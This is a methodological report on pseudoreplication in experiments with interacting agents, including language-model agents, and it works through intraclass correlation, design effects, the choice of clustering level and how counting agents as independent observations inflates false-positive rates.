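# Counting independent observations in experiments with interacting agents

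## Why interacting agents are not a random sample

In many experiments, the members of a group affect one another while the researcher measures them. These members, or agents, may be people in a laboratory market, fish in a tank, programs in a simulated city or, in much recent work, copies of a language model that exchange messages. To judge what such an experiment shows, a researcher needs to know how many independent observations it contains, and the number of agents is usually the wrong count. Ecologists, economists and statisticians dealt with this problem long before language models existed. Counting agents as independent observations is usually called pseudoreplication, a term from ecology. In this report, a population is all the agents that can influence one another, directly or through a shared environment, and a run is the course of one population from its starting state to the end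 of the experiment.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a reminder about a deadline makes language-model agents more willing to pay into a common fund. She sets up two populations of 50 agents, adds the reminder to one population's instructions, and lets the agents within each population talk to each other. At the end, 38 of the 50 agents with the reminder pay in, compared with 17 of the 50 without it. A standard test on the 100 agents gives a p-value of about 0.00002. She then reads in the logs that early on, one agent in the population with the reminder proposed that everybody put in a little. Other agents repeated the proposal, and soon most of that population had seen it. Nobody in the other population proposed anything similar. That one message could account for the whole difference between 38 and 17. The reminder may have prompted it, or it may have arisen by chance and could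 just as easily have appeared in the other population. Further analysis of these 100 agents cannot determine which.

### What the p-value takes for granted

Two observations are independent if, once the condition each came from is known, knowing one does not help predict the other. Successive coin tosses are independent in this sense. If two agents have just talked each other into something, one agent's choice helps predict the other's, so their choices are not independent.

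Sampling error is the chance difference between the average of a limited set of observations and the true average. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. It equals the standard deviation of the averages the researcher would get by repeating the whole experiment many times. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side of the estimate, and the procedure that produces it captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the condition had no effect.

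Both the interval and the p-value depend on the standard error. For an average, the standard error usually comes from the formula σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of single observations and n is their number. The variances of independent observations add up, so the sum of n observations has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n, whose square root is σ/√n. If the observations are correlated, the variance of the sum also contains a term for every pair of observations, and 50 agents make 1,225 pairs. Even if each pair contributes very little, the pairs together can contribute more than the 50 separate variances.

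In the example each agent either pays or does not, so σ is at most 0.5 and the formula gives a standard error of at most about 0.07 for the share of payers in a population. If every agent instead copies the first one to speak, the first agent's choice determines all the others, and the fifty agents provide only one independent observation. The share is then either 0 or 1, and its standard error can be as high as 0.5, about seven times the formula's maximum.

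Most populations lie between these extremes, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) describes where. It is the correlation between two agents in the same run. When it is positive, it is also the share of the total variation in the outcome that lies between runs rather than within them. At zero, two agents from the same run are no more alike than two agents from different runs of the same condition. At one, all agents in a run give the same answer. The ICC can also be negative, for instance when agents divide up roles and become less alike than agents from different runs. Together with the number of agents per run, the ICC determines the design effect, which is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average.

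### Measured, assigned and claimed about

Much of the confusion over sample size comes from using the word "unit" for different things. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, separate the entity a researcher measures, the entity she assigns to a condition, and the entity her conclusion is about. Suppose a laboratory injects pregnant mice with a drug, weighs their pups, and draws a conclusion about mice. The sample size is the number of mothers, because the laboratory assigned mothers to conditions. Weighing more pups per litter improves the estimate for each litter but doesn't increase the sample size.

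The researcher with the common fund assigned one population to each condition and measured the agents, which gave her 100 data points. She could have measured messages or rounds instead and had thousands, but she would still have had only one population per condition. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, describes the same situation in a network simulation, where a million data packets from one run, with one network layout and one random seed, are one experimental unit observed a million times. The guide recommends looking for the level at which the experiment independently redraws its conditions.

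In addition to assignment, Lazic and colleagues require that the treatment reach each experimental unit separately and that the units not influence each other. If the researcher had given the reminder to a random half of the agents in one population, she would have assigned agents individually, but the reminded agents would then have talked to the others. When a condition like this fails, Lazic and colleagues suggest using the next level up as the unit, such as the cage instead of the animal or, here, the population instead of the agent.

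An even broader claim, about language models in general, requires testing several models. A hundred runs with one model can support a conclusion about that model in that set-up, but they provide only one example of a language model. Similarly, showing that outbred mice are smarter than inbred mice requires several strains of each kind, not just a hundred mice from one strain of each, because any two strains differ in ways unrelated to inbreeding.

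Hurlbert (2013), in *Pseudofactorialism, response structures and collective responsibility*, found that a manual for the SAS statistics package used "experimental unit" and "sampling unit" as synonyms for the smallest thing that yields data. Anyone who followed that definition in the example would mistakenly count agents, or messages, as experimental units.

### Where the correlation comes from

Agents in one run can resemble each other because they started alike, because the same things happened to them, or because they affected one another.

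Shared starting conditions are the easiest source of dependence to overlook. The agents in a run often start with the same randomly drawn map, opening prices or set of invented personalities. If that draw changes from run to run, agents in the same run are more alike than agents in different runs, as littermates are. Anything that stays the same in every run, such as the model and its instructions, shifts all the runs together. It therefore does not make agents in the same run more alike than agents in different runs of the same condition, but it does limit the conclusions to the model and instructions used.

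A shared environment correlates agents even if they never communicate. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, describes rows of aquaria in which all the tanks of one treatment share a water circulation system. A motor failure or a contaminated pipe then affects every tank of that treatment and no others, which looks exactly like a treatment effect. For software agents, the counterpart may be a price they all face, a tool that fails for all of them, or an item of simulated news.

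Mutual influence differs because the experiment itself creates it by putting the agents in contact. It can occur even in a design that looks sound. *Pseudoreplication Revisited* (Heffner, Butler and Reilly, 1996) describes a hypothetical experiment with 20 female rodents, each caged alone, ten of them fed chow that contains a grass compound suspected of starting the breeding season. The design appears to have ten replicates (separate experimental units under the same condition) for each diet. But females in heat release airborne chemical cues that bring other females into heat, so females in the same room do not respond independently. One early responder could bring the rest into heat, in both groups.

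Mutual influence can also grow as a run proceeds. Language-model agents influence each other mostly through text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that an agent's decisions depend on its accumulated history, which includes earlier messages from other agents. A proposal that an agent reads in round 2 may still be in its memory in round 20, when it writes something that others will read. Agents can also influence each other through their environment. For example, if they draw on a common stock of fish, each catch leaves less for the others.

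Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tried to isolate the effect of interaction. In each run, they gave eight copies of one language model private briefs about how to divide a budget, then split them into two separate groups that talked for 30 rounds. Every five rounds, they asked the agents for their views. The wording of the answers became steadily more similar within each group, relative to the similarity between groups. This measure stayed flat in a control condition where agents had the same briefs and a matching number of model calls but wrote alone. The convergence therefore came from contact rather than from the shared briefs or the passage of time.

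Zheng and colleagues' main result supports their paper's title less strongly than it first appears to. Agents that had talked changed their answers to an unrelated ten-item personality questionnaire more than agents that had received only the briefs. But this is a difference in average drift, which can rise in every run without the agents in a run becoming more alike. The ICC bears directly on independence, and their estimates of it were small, between −0.079 and 0.129 in the four primary sets of runs. They also could not clearly distinguish the effect of talking from that of writing alone on the questionnaire (p = 0.143 in one scenario and 0.392 in the other). With at most eight runs per condition in each scenario, these estimates are rough, and an ICC for the whole run may miss similarity that exists only within each group. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that interaction makes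 agents alike in everything. Correlation can differ between outcomes, so agents can come to share a vocabulary while their answers on another subject stay nearly independent.

### Pseudoreplication

Stuart Hurlbert, an ecologist at San Diego State University, coined the term "pseudoreplication" after years of reading field experiments. He first noticed the weak designs in the early 1970s, while reviewing research on pesticides in lakes and ponds, as he recounts in *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine* (Hurlbert, 1993). One referee of his 1984 article objected that it contained nothing new. The mistake was indeed old. Hurlbert traces it to Ronald Fisher, the founder of modern experimental design, who in 1923 tested the effect of manure on potatoes in a field where only one half had been manured.

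Hurlbert defines pseudoreplication as the use of inferential statistics, such as significance tests, to test for a treatment effect when either the treatments have no replicates (though there may be many samples) or the replicates are not statistically independent. The fault lies in the combination of design and analysis. A researcher who runs one population per condition can describe what happened without committing pseudoreplication, but she commits it if she reports a p-value for the treatment effect. The term has since spread well beyond ecology, although Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that the worry rests on misunderstandings of hypothesis testing.

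An imaginary herbicide trial in the 1984 article shows why more data can make a false result more likely. A field has 52 beetles per square metre in one half and 50 in the other. The researcher sprays one half with a herbicide that, by assumption, does nothing to beetles, and then takes samples from both. With a significance threshold of 5%, a valid test would wrongly report an effect 5% of the time. The actual rate is 6% with 3 samples from each half, 16% with 30, 42% with 100 and 88% with 300. The rate rises because more samples make it easier to detect the real difference between the halves, which existed before the spraying. If the researcher instead assigns the herbicide at random to many small plots across the field, the rate stays at 5% however many plots she uses. Enlarging the two populations in the common-fund example from 50 agents to 5,000 would be like taking more samples from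 the same two halves.

In simple pseudoreplication, one of several kinds Hurlbert distinguished, each treatment has only one experimental unit, and the researcher treats several samples from it as replicates. The common-fund experiment is an example. Single runs are not rare in this field. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) calls earlier simulations' reliance on them a critical limitation. That study ran its simulated online forum 30 times.

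Temporal pseudoreplication differs only in that the samples are taken one after another. A researcher might run one population per condition for 200 rounds, compute the average payment in each round, and test the 200 averages from one condition against the 200 from another. Each round starts where the last one ended, so if a population settles on generosity early, its later averages will repeat the same information.

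Sacrificial pseudoreplication occurs when an experiment has replicates but the researcher pools them, for example by combining three populations of 50 agents per condition into one sample of 150. Pooling discards the information on how much runs of the same condition differ, which a test needs. Hurlbert gives an example about the effect of foxes on the sex ratio of voles, with two fenced plots and two open ones. Males made up 63% and 56% of the catch in the fenced plots, and 60% and 43% in the open ones. Pooling all the animals gives 61% against 44% and a significant result. Nearly all of that difference comes from one open plot, which had an unusual ratio and supplied 227 of the 303 animals. A t test on the four percentages, the kind of test Hurlbert recommends, gives a p-value of nearly 0.5.

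Hurlbert reviewed 176 experimental studies in 156 papers, most of them from the late 1970s, and found pseudoreplication in 27% of the studies. Only 101 of the studies used inferential statistics, without which the error is impossible, and 48% of those contained it. He called the sample representative, though not random. The error was most common where replication was hardest, affecting half of all the studies of small mammals but only a tenth of those of freshwater plankton. Researchers experimenting with language models are also tempted to skip replication, since a second population takes as much computing as the first.

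Later surveys used different samples and criteria, so their results do not establish a trend. Heffner and colleagues examined 119 field experiments from 1991 and 1992 and found pseudoreplication in 12%. Their initial figure was 29%, but it fell when the experimenters supplied details missing from their papers, which suggests that counts based on the papers alone can be too high. In a random sample of 200 animal studies from 2011 to 2016, all of which treated parents and measured offspring, Lazic and colleagues found pseudoreplication in 46% and a correct sample size in 22%. The remaining 32% did not report enough detail to tell.

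## Finding the independent unit in a design

A researcher can usually identify the experimental unit before she runs anything, from a description of the design alone. The procedure has four steps.

1. List every channel through which one agent can affect another. Messages are the obvious one, but agents can also affect each other through a shared memory, prices, common resources or rankings.
2. Join all the agents that any channel connects, directly or through other agents. If A can affect B and B can affect C, all three belong to one group.
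3. Find the level at which the researcher assigned the conditions. It may be the agent, the group or the whole run.
4. Compare the groupings from steps 2 and 3, and take the larger one as the unit.

In the common-fund experiment, both groupings put the 50 agents of a population together, which leaves one unit per condition.

The list in step 1 should include channels that agents could have used, even if the logs show little traffic on them. An agent may act differently because it waited for a message that never came. Removing channels after seeing the results would also let a researcher choose her own sample size.

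Usually one grouping fits inside the other, and the larger one gives the independent units. If the groupings only partly overlap, the researcher has to combine all agents linked by either grouping into one unit, including those linked through other agents. Suppose agents talk in groups of three and she assigns conditions by computer. If a group has members on two computers, all the agents on both computers belong to the same unit. She may end up with far fewer units than groups or computers.

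The independent unit can differ between outcomes of the same experiment. When agents make their first choice before any contact, step 2 keeps them separate, so only the assignment determines the unit for that choice. By round 20, the same agents may form a single unit.

### Interference and partial interference

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment through potential outcomes, which are the outcomes an agent would have under each treatment it might receive. Let zᵢ be 1 if agent i gets the reminder and 0 if it doesn't. If only its own treatment matters, agent i has two potential outcomes, Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0), and the reminder's effect on it is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives an example where this assumption can fail. One baby's weight does not normally depend on whether another baby is breastfed, but in crowded conditions it might,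 because babies who are not breastfed may have weaker immune systems and pass infections on.

Statisticians call this kind of dependence interference. When it occurs, agent i's potential outcome must be written as a function of every agent's treatment, Yᵢ(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ). With 50 agents, each agent has 2⁵⁰ potential outcomes (about a thousand trillion) instead of two, which is more than any experiment could estimate.

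In *Toward Causal Inference With Interference*, Hudgens and Halloran (2008) faced this problem with infectious diseases, where one person's vaccination can protect another. According to *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, they assumed that people belong to separate groups, with interference possible within a group but not between groups. This is called partial interference. The potential outcome of agent i is then Yᵢ(z₁, …, zₘ), where the list covers only the m members of its group. A group of five has 32 possible lists. Step 2 of the procedure finds the smallest groups for which the assumption holds.

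If the researcher assigns all members of a group to the same condition, either every member is treated or none is. The group then has two potential outcomes, just as a single agent does without interference, and she can compare treated groups with untreated ones in the ordinary way. Treating only some members of a group lets her study how the effect spreads, but it requires special estimators.

This notation represents how other agents' treatments affect an agent. Other agents' chance behaviour, such as the early proposal in the common-fund experiment, affects the agent through the same interactions, so giving all agents the same treatment does not make them independent.

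### Five common designs

The simplest design with interacting agents is the fixed pair. Suppose 100 agents negotiate in 50 pairs, and no agent communicates outside its pair. If the researcher assigned a condition to each pair separately, she has 50 independent units. If she gave the two members of each pair different instructions, she still has 50, because each pair provides one difference between its members.

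Closed groups work the same way, so 48 agents in eight separate groups of six make eight units. The channels that connect groups meant to be separate are often ones the researcher added for convenience, such as a public ranking of all the groups or a single market price. Either would reduce the eight units to one.

Smaller groups provide more units, but they can also change the behaviour under study. *Session-effects in the laboratory* (Fréchette, 2012) simulates players who meet in pairs for ten periods and choose between options A and B. A player prefers B only if he expects more than 60% of the others to choose it, and he bases that expectation on the partners he has met. About 40% choose B at the start. By the tenth period, nobody chose B in a population of 160,000, and 2% did in populations of 16. When Fréchette split each population of 16 into four closed groups, the share was 17%,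 because a player in a small group keeps meeting the same few people and can go on believing that B is popular. The split would give a researcher four times as many units, but the behaviour in them would be less like that of a large population.

Agents that rotate partners within a session are less independent than agents in fixed pairs, even though nobody stays with the same partner. Counting the agent itself, an agent's first choice can have reached two agents after one round, four after two rounds, and sixteen after four. A session of 16 agents contains eight independent groups if the pairs are fixed, but soon contains only one if partners rotate. Economists use rotation because it makes it harder for two agents to build up a private arrangement, but it does this by spreading influence more widely.

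One large connected network is one unit, however many agents it has. If 1,000 agents on a simulated social platform can reach each other through chains of followers, step 2 joins them all. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) mentions advertisements that lift purchases of designer clothes among teenagers who never saw the ads, and a treatment could spread the same way on such a platform. Researchers sometimes divide a network into clusters with few links between them and treat the clusters as units. The bias of the usual estimators then grows with the number of links between clusters, according to *Estimating the total treatment effect in randomized experiments with unknown network structure*. This may be the best available compromise for a real social platform, which nobody can run twice, but a researcher with simulated agents can run the whole network again.

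In the last design, agents only answer the same questionnaire. Suppose a researcher queries a language model 1,000 times, starting a new conversation each time and picking one of two wordings at random. No channel connects the agents, and she assigned a wording to each one separately, so she has 1,000 independent units. As before, this count is valid only for claims about that configuration, which here includes the two exact wordings. If the agents instead answer one after another in a single conversation, they are no longer independent, because each can read the earlier answers.

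Asking each agent more questions doesn't add independent units. Kim (2022) illustrates the mistake of counting each answer as a unit in *Clustering standard errors at the "session" level*. In the example, ten people, five per condition, each provide one number, and a t-test finds no significant difference (p = 0.81). An assistant then copies the data until each number appears 50 times, and the same test on the 500 entries gives p = 0.049. Real answers from one agent are rarely identical, but they tend to be similar, so treating them as independent also makes the p-value too small.

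### The dispute over sessions

Participants in economics experiments come to the laboratory in sessions, often of one or two dozen people, and everybody in a session usually gets the same treatment. Economists disagree about whether the session or the participant should count as the independent unit. Many use cluster-robust standard errors, which allow any correlation within a cluster of observations but assume that different clusters are independent. Kim looked at 322 papers with laboratory data that *Experimental Economics* published between 2010 and 2020 and found that 40 clustered by participant and 34 by session.

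In his article, Fréchette mainly tries to say what the problem is. He defines a session effect as correlation within a session that remains after controlling for the relevant factors. The effect is static if its source, such as the person conducting the session, stays constant throughout, and dynamic if it results from what happens during the session. One example of a dynamic effect comes from a game in which players repeatedly choose a number from 1 to 7, and any number is a stable outcome once everybody has chosen it. The median in the first period differed between sessions, but in all 12 sessions it remained the median in every later period.

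This distinction explains why the standard remedies can fail. Participants who make only one decision can't react to each other, but they still share an experimenter, as do closed subgroups within a session. Some economists use a "turnpike" matching scheme, in which a participant cannot influence anybody she will meet later. This removes the motive to behave strategically towards future partners, but participants can still imitate what they have seen.

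Even session averages are not always independent. Fréchette imagines an auction experiment in which participants overbid whenever a tall research assistant runs the session. Bids are then too high in all of that assistant's sessions, so those sessions are not independent of each other. Analyzing the data by session cannot correct this. The researcher has to prevent it when scheduling sessions, just as a researcher using software agents has to prevent accidental contact between runs.

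Kim argues that economists should rarely cluster by session, and warns that doing so can produce false positives. In Kim's view, static effects are a reason to randomise the order of sessions and keep conditions alike, but they do not justify clustering by session. Kim argues that the experimental design should determine the clustering level. If participants repeatedly make the same kind of decision, the researcher intends each person's own choices to be similar. She does not usually intend participants to influence each other's choices in a particular direction, so she should cluster by participant.

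The warning is correct, but the problem comes from having too few sessions. Kim simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect, so the tests should have reported one only 5% of the time. With four sessions per treatment, tests that clustered by session reported an effect about 10% of the time, whether participants imitated each other, did the opposite of each other, or chose at random. When participants chose at random, every observation was independent, so correlation cannot be the cause. In a footnote, Kim attributes the excess mainly to the small number of sessions. With eight sessions per treatment, the rate fell to between 5% and 7%.

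Clustering by participant did well in these simulations when participants ignored each other, with a rate of about 5%. The rate was 13% when they influenced each other most strongly, and it stayed there with eight sessions per treatment. Adding sessions therefore fixes the problem with session clustering but not the one with participant clustering.

Another of Kim's examples has only two sessions per treatment. The treatment averages are 21.55 and 24.15. Clustering by session gives a t-statistic of 4.43, which makes the difference look highly significant, while clustering by participant gives 0.63. Judging from the published figures, an ordinary t-test on the four session averages, which accounts for their small number, would give a p-value of about 0.07. So the session can be the right unit here even though the usual formula for clustered standard errors is the wrong way to test the difference.

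Kim's simulations leave out static effects, on the assumption that the experimenter has dealt with them. Randomising the order of sessions prevents static effects from systematically favouring one treatment, but one treatment can still get the luckier sessions in any given experiment, and the standard error has to reflect that possibility. In an earlier version of his paper, *Session Effects in the Laboratory* (Fréchette, 2006), Fréchette simulated auctions with four sessions of 16 bidders per treatment and gave each session a random shift in bidding unrelated to the treatment. Clustering by participant gave a false positive 64% of the time, compared with 8% for clustering by session. When the only session effect was that bidders reacted to each other, the rates were 15% and 7%.

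Clustering by session gave correct inference, but when both kinds of session effect were present, it missed a real treatment effect about 85% of the time. Clustering by participant missed the effect much less often, but it also reported an effect in most of the simulations that had none, so its detections were weak evidence of a real effect.

Kim cites earlier work by Abadie, Athey, Imbens and Wooldridge for the idea that the design should determine how to cluster, but their rule does not support Kim's conclusion for most laboratory experiments. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie et al., 2023) uses "design" to mean how the researcher sampled units and assigned treatments. If she assigned a treatment to whole clusters, she should cluster at that level, even if she sampled individuals at random. A researcher who gives everyone in a laboratory session the same treatment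 has assigned it by session. It does not matter whether she intended the participants to resemble each other.

The rule does support Kim against another common argument. Abadie and colleagues show that correlation within a group is neither necessary nor sufficient for clustering to be required, though many researchers cluster whenever they find it. A researcher who estimates a country's average income from a random sample of its people does not need to cluster by region, even though people in the same region have similar incomes. Likewise, if she assigns treatments individually and the participants do not interact, session effects alone don't require her to cluster by session.

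Abadie and colleagues show how much treatment assignment matters, using 2000 US census data on about 2.6 million people in 52 clusters (the states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico). They first estimated how earnings differ between places with many college-educated residents and places with few. Everybody in a state has the same value of this "treatment", and clustering by state made the standard error 26 times larger. They then used each person's own college attendance as the treatment. Conventional clustering again made the standard error more than 20 times larger, but a method that accounted for the variation in attendance within states made it only about three times larger.

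The design-based rule assumes no interference between units, because its mathematics gives each unit only two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without. Interacting agents can violate this assumption. If a researcher assigned reminders at random within one chat room, the rule would wrongly count each agent as an independent unit. The procedure therefore checks for channels as well as assignments and uses the larger grouping.

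The sampling half of the rule matters too. Abadie and colleagues often have data from every cluster they care about, such as all the states. But someone studying a configuration of agents wants to know what it would do in general, and has only a few of the unlimited runs it could produce. If a treatment works better in some runs than in others, her standard error has to include that variation, even if she assigned the treatment within each run.

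For populations of talking agents, the two economists disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Kim accepts clustering by session when participants strongly influence each other in the same direction or when their interaction is the subject of the study. Fréchette thinks large static effects are rare in well-run laboratories, and that many experiments should worry more about repeated observations of the same person. Kim is also right that splitting an experiment into many small sessions has drawbacks. A participant who plays ten games with random partners has a 28% chance of never meeting the same person twice in a session of 40, but only a 2% chance in a session of 16.

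### A simulation of 134,300 students

A large agent count is not always a mistake. *An Agent-Based Simulation of Regularity-Driven Student Attrition* (Paz, 2025) examines a rule at an Argentine university under which students who finish a course must pass its final exam within a limited period or retake the course. Paz simulated 1,343 engineering students for 61 periods and repeated the simulation 100 times with different random seeds. About 32% of the students dropped out, and Paz attributes 86% of those dropouts to courses that expired under the rule. The paper reports 134,300 agent observations, which looks like a clear case of pseudoreplication.

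Whether each student is an independent unit depends on whether the students affect each other. In the published description, they apparently don't. A student chooses courses by their difficulty, their workload and, if he plans ahead, their deadlines. How much he learns depends on his own ability, effort and stress, and his decision to leave depends on his own stress, sense of belonging and record of expired courses. No formula includes another student's state, and the courses have no enrollment limit, so students don't compete for places. Paz also lists peer influence among the things the model leaves out.

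The random draws in the description also belong to individual students, and every run has the same mix of 13 student types. A run is therefore a batch of 1,343 separate simulations. When Paz compares student types, whose dropout rates range from 13% to 49%, the student can be the unit and 134,300 is a defensible count. When he compares exam rules, every student in a run faces the same rule, so the procedure makes the run the unit. If the students are independent, using the run as the unit loses almost no precision, because the average of 100 run averages is as precise as the average of all the students.

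The results give a reason to doubt that the students are fully independent. Paz's confidence interval for the overall dropout rate, calculated by resampling whole runs, extends 0.42 percentage points to either side. For 134,300 independent students, the standard formula gives about 0.25. The reported interval implies that the variance between runs was almost three times what independent students would produce, and with 100 runs, chance is not a plausible explanation. Either the program contains some shared element that the paper does not describe, or the interval is wrong. Researchers who believe their agents don't interact can make the same comparison, which may reveal a channel they forgot to list.

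Suppose Paz added peer influence to the model, so that students became more likely to leave when their friends did. A few early departures could then lead many other students to leave in one run but not in another. The sample size would be 100 runs, and the interval based on whole runs would remain valid, but his significance tests that treat each student as a separate observation would be invalid.

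With either count, the precision applies only to the model. Paz set the model's parameters from the records of 1,343 real students in one degree programme, and running the simulation another hundred times would add no information about students beyond what is in those records.

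## Working out how far a wrong count overstates confidence

If Paz's reported interval is correct, the variance of his run averages was almost three times what it would be with independent students. This ratio is called a design effect, and a researcher can use it to calculate how often a test that treats each agent as an independent observation will give a false positive.

### From correlated pairs to a design effect

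Suppose an experiment runs one configuration k times, with m agents in each run. Each agent's outcome has variance σ², the outcomes of two agents in the same run have correlation ρ (the ICC), and outcomes in different runs are independent. Four steps give the variance of the average outcome over all the agents.

1. Two agents in the same run have covariance ρσ², because a correlation is a covariance divided by the variance.
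2. The variance of the sum of a run's outcomes contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, since each of the m agents has m − 1 others to be correlated with. It is therefore mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², or mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].
3. Dividing the sum by m gives the run's average and divides the variance by m², which leaves σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m.
4. The overall average is the average of k independent run averages, so its variance is σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/(km).

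With independent agents, the variance would be σ²/(km). The ratio of the actual variance to this one is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced the idea for samples of people drawn by neighbourhood, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). Confidence intervals widen by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes them about 22% wider.

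The effective sample size is the number of uncorrelated observations that would give the same precision. It equals km/[1 + (m − 1)ρ], or m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] for a single run. The variance of a run's average is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m], and adding agents shrinks only the second term. The variance never falls below ρσ², so when ρ is positive, one run can never give more precision than 1/ρ independent agents would. If ρ is 0.05, the limit is 20 agents, however large the run is.

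The ceiling holds only if ρ stays the same as the population grows, and it may not. ρ is the average correlation over all pairs in a run, and some pairs may be much more alike than others. *Efficient design of geographically-defined clusters with spatial autocorrelation* (2020) deals with surveys in which correlation fades with distance, so the effective sample size depends on how far apart the sampled people live. In a large network where agents influence only their near neighbours, most pairs may be almost uncorrelated. Adding distant agents then lowers the average ρ and raises the ceiling. The influence of a shared price or a public ranking would not be limited to near neighbours.

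### How often a test that counts agents goes wrong

In runs of eight agents with an ICC of 0.129, the largest value that Zheng and colleagues estimated, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.129 = 1.90. Each run therefore provides as much information as 8/1.90 = 4.2 independent agents. A difference between two conditions is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If a researcher counts each agent as an independent observation, her standard error is too small by a factor of √1.90, or 1.38, so she will report an effect whenever the difference exceeds 1.96/1.38 = 1.42 true standard errors. When the treatment has no effect, a normally distributed difference is that large about 16% of the time.

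In a run of 1,000 agents, a much smaller ICC causes a far larger error. With ρ = 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99, so the effective sample size is about 91 agents. Counting all 1,000 agents as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of 3.32. Any difference above 0.59 true standard errors then counts as significant, which happens about 55% of the time when the treatment has no effect. Increasing the run to 10,000 agents would raise the effective sample size only from 91 to 99, while a second run of 1,000 would add another 91.

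The same calculation gives the following false-positive rates for a test that should have a rate of 5%.

| ICC | 8 agents per run | 50 agents per run | 1,000 agents per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 5% | 6% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 11% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 42% | 85% |

An ICC of 0.001 would be mistaken for zero in almost any analysis, yet with 1,000 agents per run it more than triples the false-positive rate. If the excess variance in Paz's simulation came from correlated students, their ICC was only about 0.0014. In the common-fund experiment, which had 50 agents per run, an ICC of 0.1 would raise the p-value from 0.00002 to about 0.08.

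The number of runs doesn't appear in this calculation. More runs shrink the true and mistaken standard errors in the same proportion, so the false-positive rate doesn't change. This is why, in Kim's simulations, adding sessions didn't lower the false-positive rate of tests that clustered by participant.

Some researchers ignore clustering when the design effect is below 2, as it is in the example with eight agents. Lai and Kwok (2015), in *Examining the Rule of Thumb of Not Using Multilevel Modeling*, tested this rule on simulated data with different design effects, cluster sizes and numbers of clusters. They concluded that researchers should not apply it when they are studying the effect of something that varies between clusters, or when clusters have fewer than ten members. Both exceptions apply to the example, because the experimental condition varies between runs and each run has eight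 agents.

All these rates assume that the researcher assigned whole runs to conditions. If she instead gave the reminder to half the agents in every run, anything shared within a run would affect both halves equally and cancel out of the comparison. The variance of the difference would then be 1 − ρ times the value for independent agents, provided the correlation is the same for every pair. Treating the agents as independent would therefore make the test slightly too cautious when ρ is positive. *Comparing raw score difference, multilevel modeling, and structural equation modeling methods* describes the same reversal for pairs of people, where ignoring the pairing can produce false positives for a factor that differs between pairs and can hide a real effect of a factor that differs within them. The reminder could still spread between agents in a run, so the comparison may miss part of its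 effect.

### Fixed resources and consensus

An ICC can be negative when one agent's gain is another's loss. Kenny, Kashy and Cook (2006), in *Dyadic Data Analysis*, a textbook on data from pairs, mention two people sharing a fixed reward. The more one gets, the less the other gets, so their shares have a correlation of −1. *Defining, Measuring, and Dealing with Nonindependence*, a set of workshop slides, lists other causes, such as a division of housework or one person becoming more distant because the other is very friendly.

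In larger groups, the ICC can't be close to −1. A variance can't be negative, so 1 + (m − 1)ρ must be at least zero, and ρ can't be lower than −1/(m − 1). Suppose 50 agents fish from a stock of 1,000 until nothing is left. The average catch is 20 in every run, so the ICC is −1/49, or about −0.02. This is the strongest negative dependence that 50 agents can have, even though it is close to zero.

When the ICC is negative and the researcher assigns whole runs, the design effect is below 1. Counting agents then overstates the uncertainty, so the test produces too few false positives and misses real effects. If agents in the same run receive different instructions, a negative ICC has the opposite effect, and counting agents overstates confidence. Suppose two agents split a fixed sum and only one has the reminder. Whatever one gains by chance the other loses, so the difference between them changes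 by twice that amount. The ICC is −1, the factor 1 − ρ equals 2, and a test that treats the two agents as independent gives a false positive about 17% of the time.

Many programs cannot report negative dependence because they estimate the ICC as the variance between runs divided by the total variance, a ratio that cannot fall below zero. Kenny (2024), in *Unit of Analysis*, prefers to treat dependence as a correlation for this reason. A reported ICC of exactly zero may therefore mean that agents in the same run were less alike than agents in different runs.

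At the other extreme, the agents have to agree on the outcome. If each pair of people must settle on a joint opinion, both members have the same score and the ICC is 1. The ICC is nearly as high when a population converges on one name for an object or one price for a good, so the design effect is close to m, the number of agents. The ICC is high only if different runs can settle on different answers, because if every run settles on the same one, the outcome doesn't vary and the ICC is undefined.

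One set of runs can therefore have a negative ICC for the number of fish each agent catches and an ICC near 1 for the fishing rule the agents adopt. Even a single measurement can have several effective sample sizes. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) examines counts of scores above a threshold in clustered data. In one data set, 1,000 rows were worth about 217 independent observations when the threshold was the median and about 621 when it was the 95th percentile. Agents' payments could likewise have one effective sample size for whether an agent paid more than the median and another for whether it was among the most generous.

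### Estimating the correlation

To estimate ρ, a researcher compares the variation between run averages with the variation among agents within runs. The between-run mean square, MSB, is m times the variance of the k run averages. The within-run mean square, MSW, is the sum of the agents' squared differences from their own run's average, divided by k(m − 1).

By step 3 of the derivation, MSB is on average σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. MSW is on average σ²(1 − ρ), because the part of the outcome that the agents in a run share drops out when she subtracts the run's average. The difference MSB − MSW is then mρσ² on average, and MSB + (m − 1)MSW is mσ². Dividing the one by the other gives the estimate:

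ρ̂ = (MSB − MSW) / [MSB + (m − 1)MSW]

If the data include several conditions, the analyst has to compare each run's average with the average of its own condition. Otherwise a real treatment effect would look like correlation within runs. With only one run per condition, the two averages are the same, so the analyst can't estimate ρ from the experiment.

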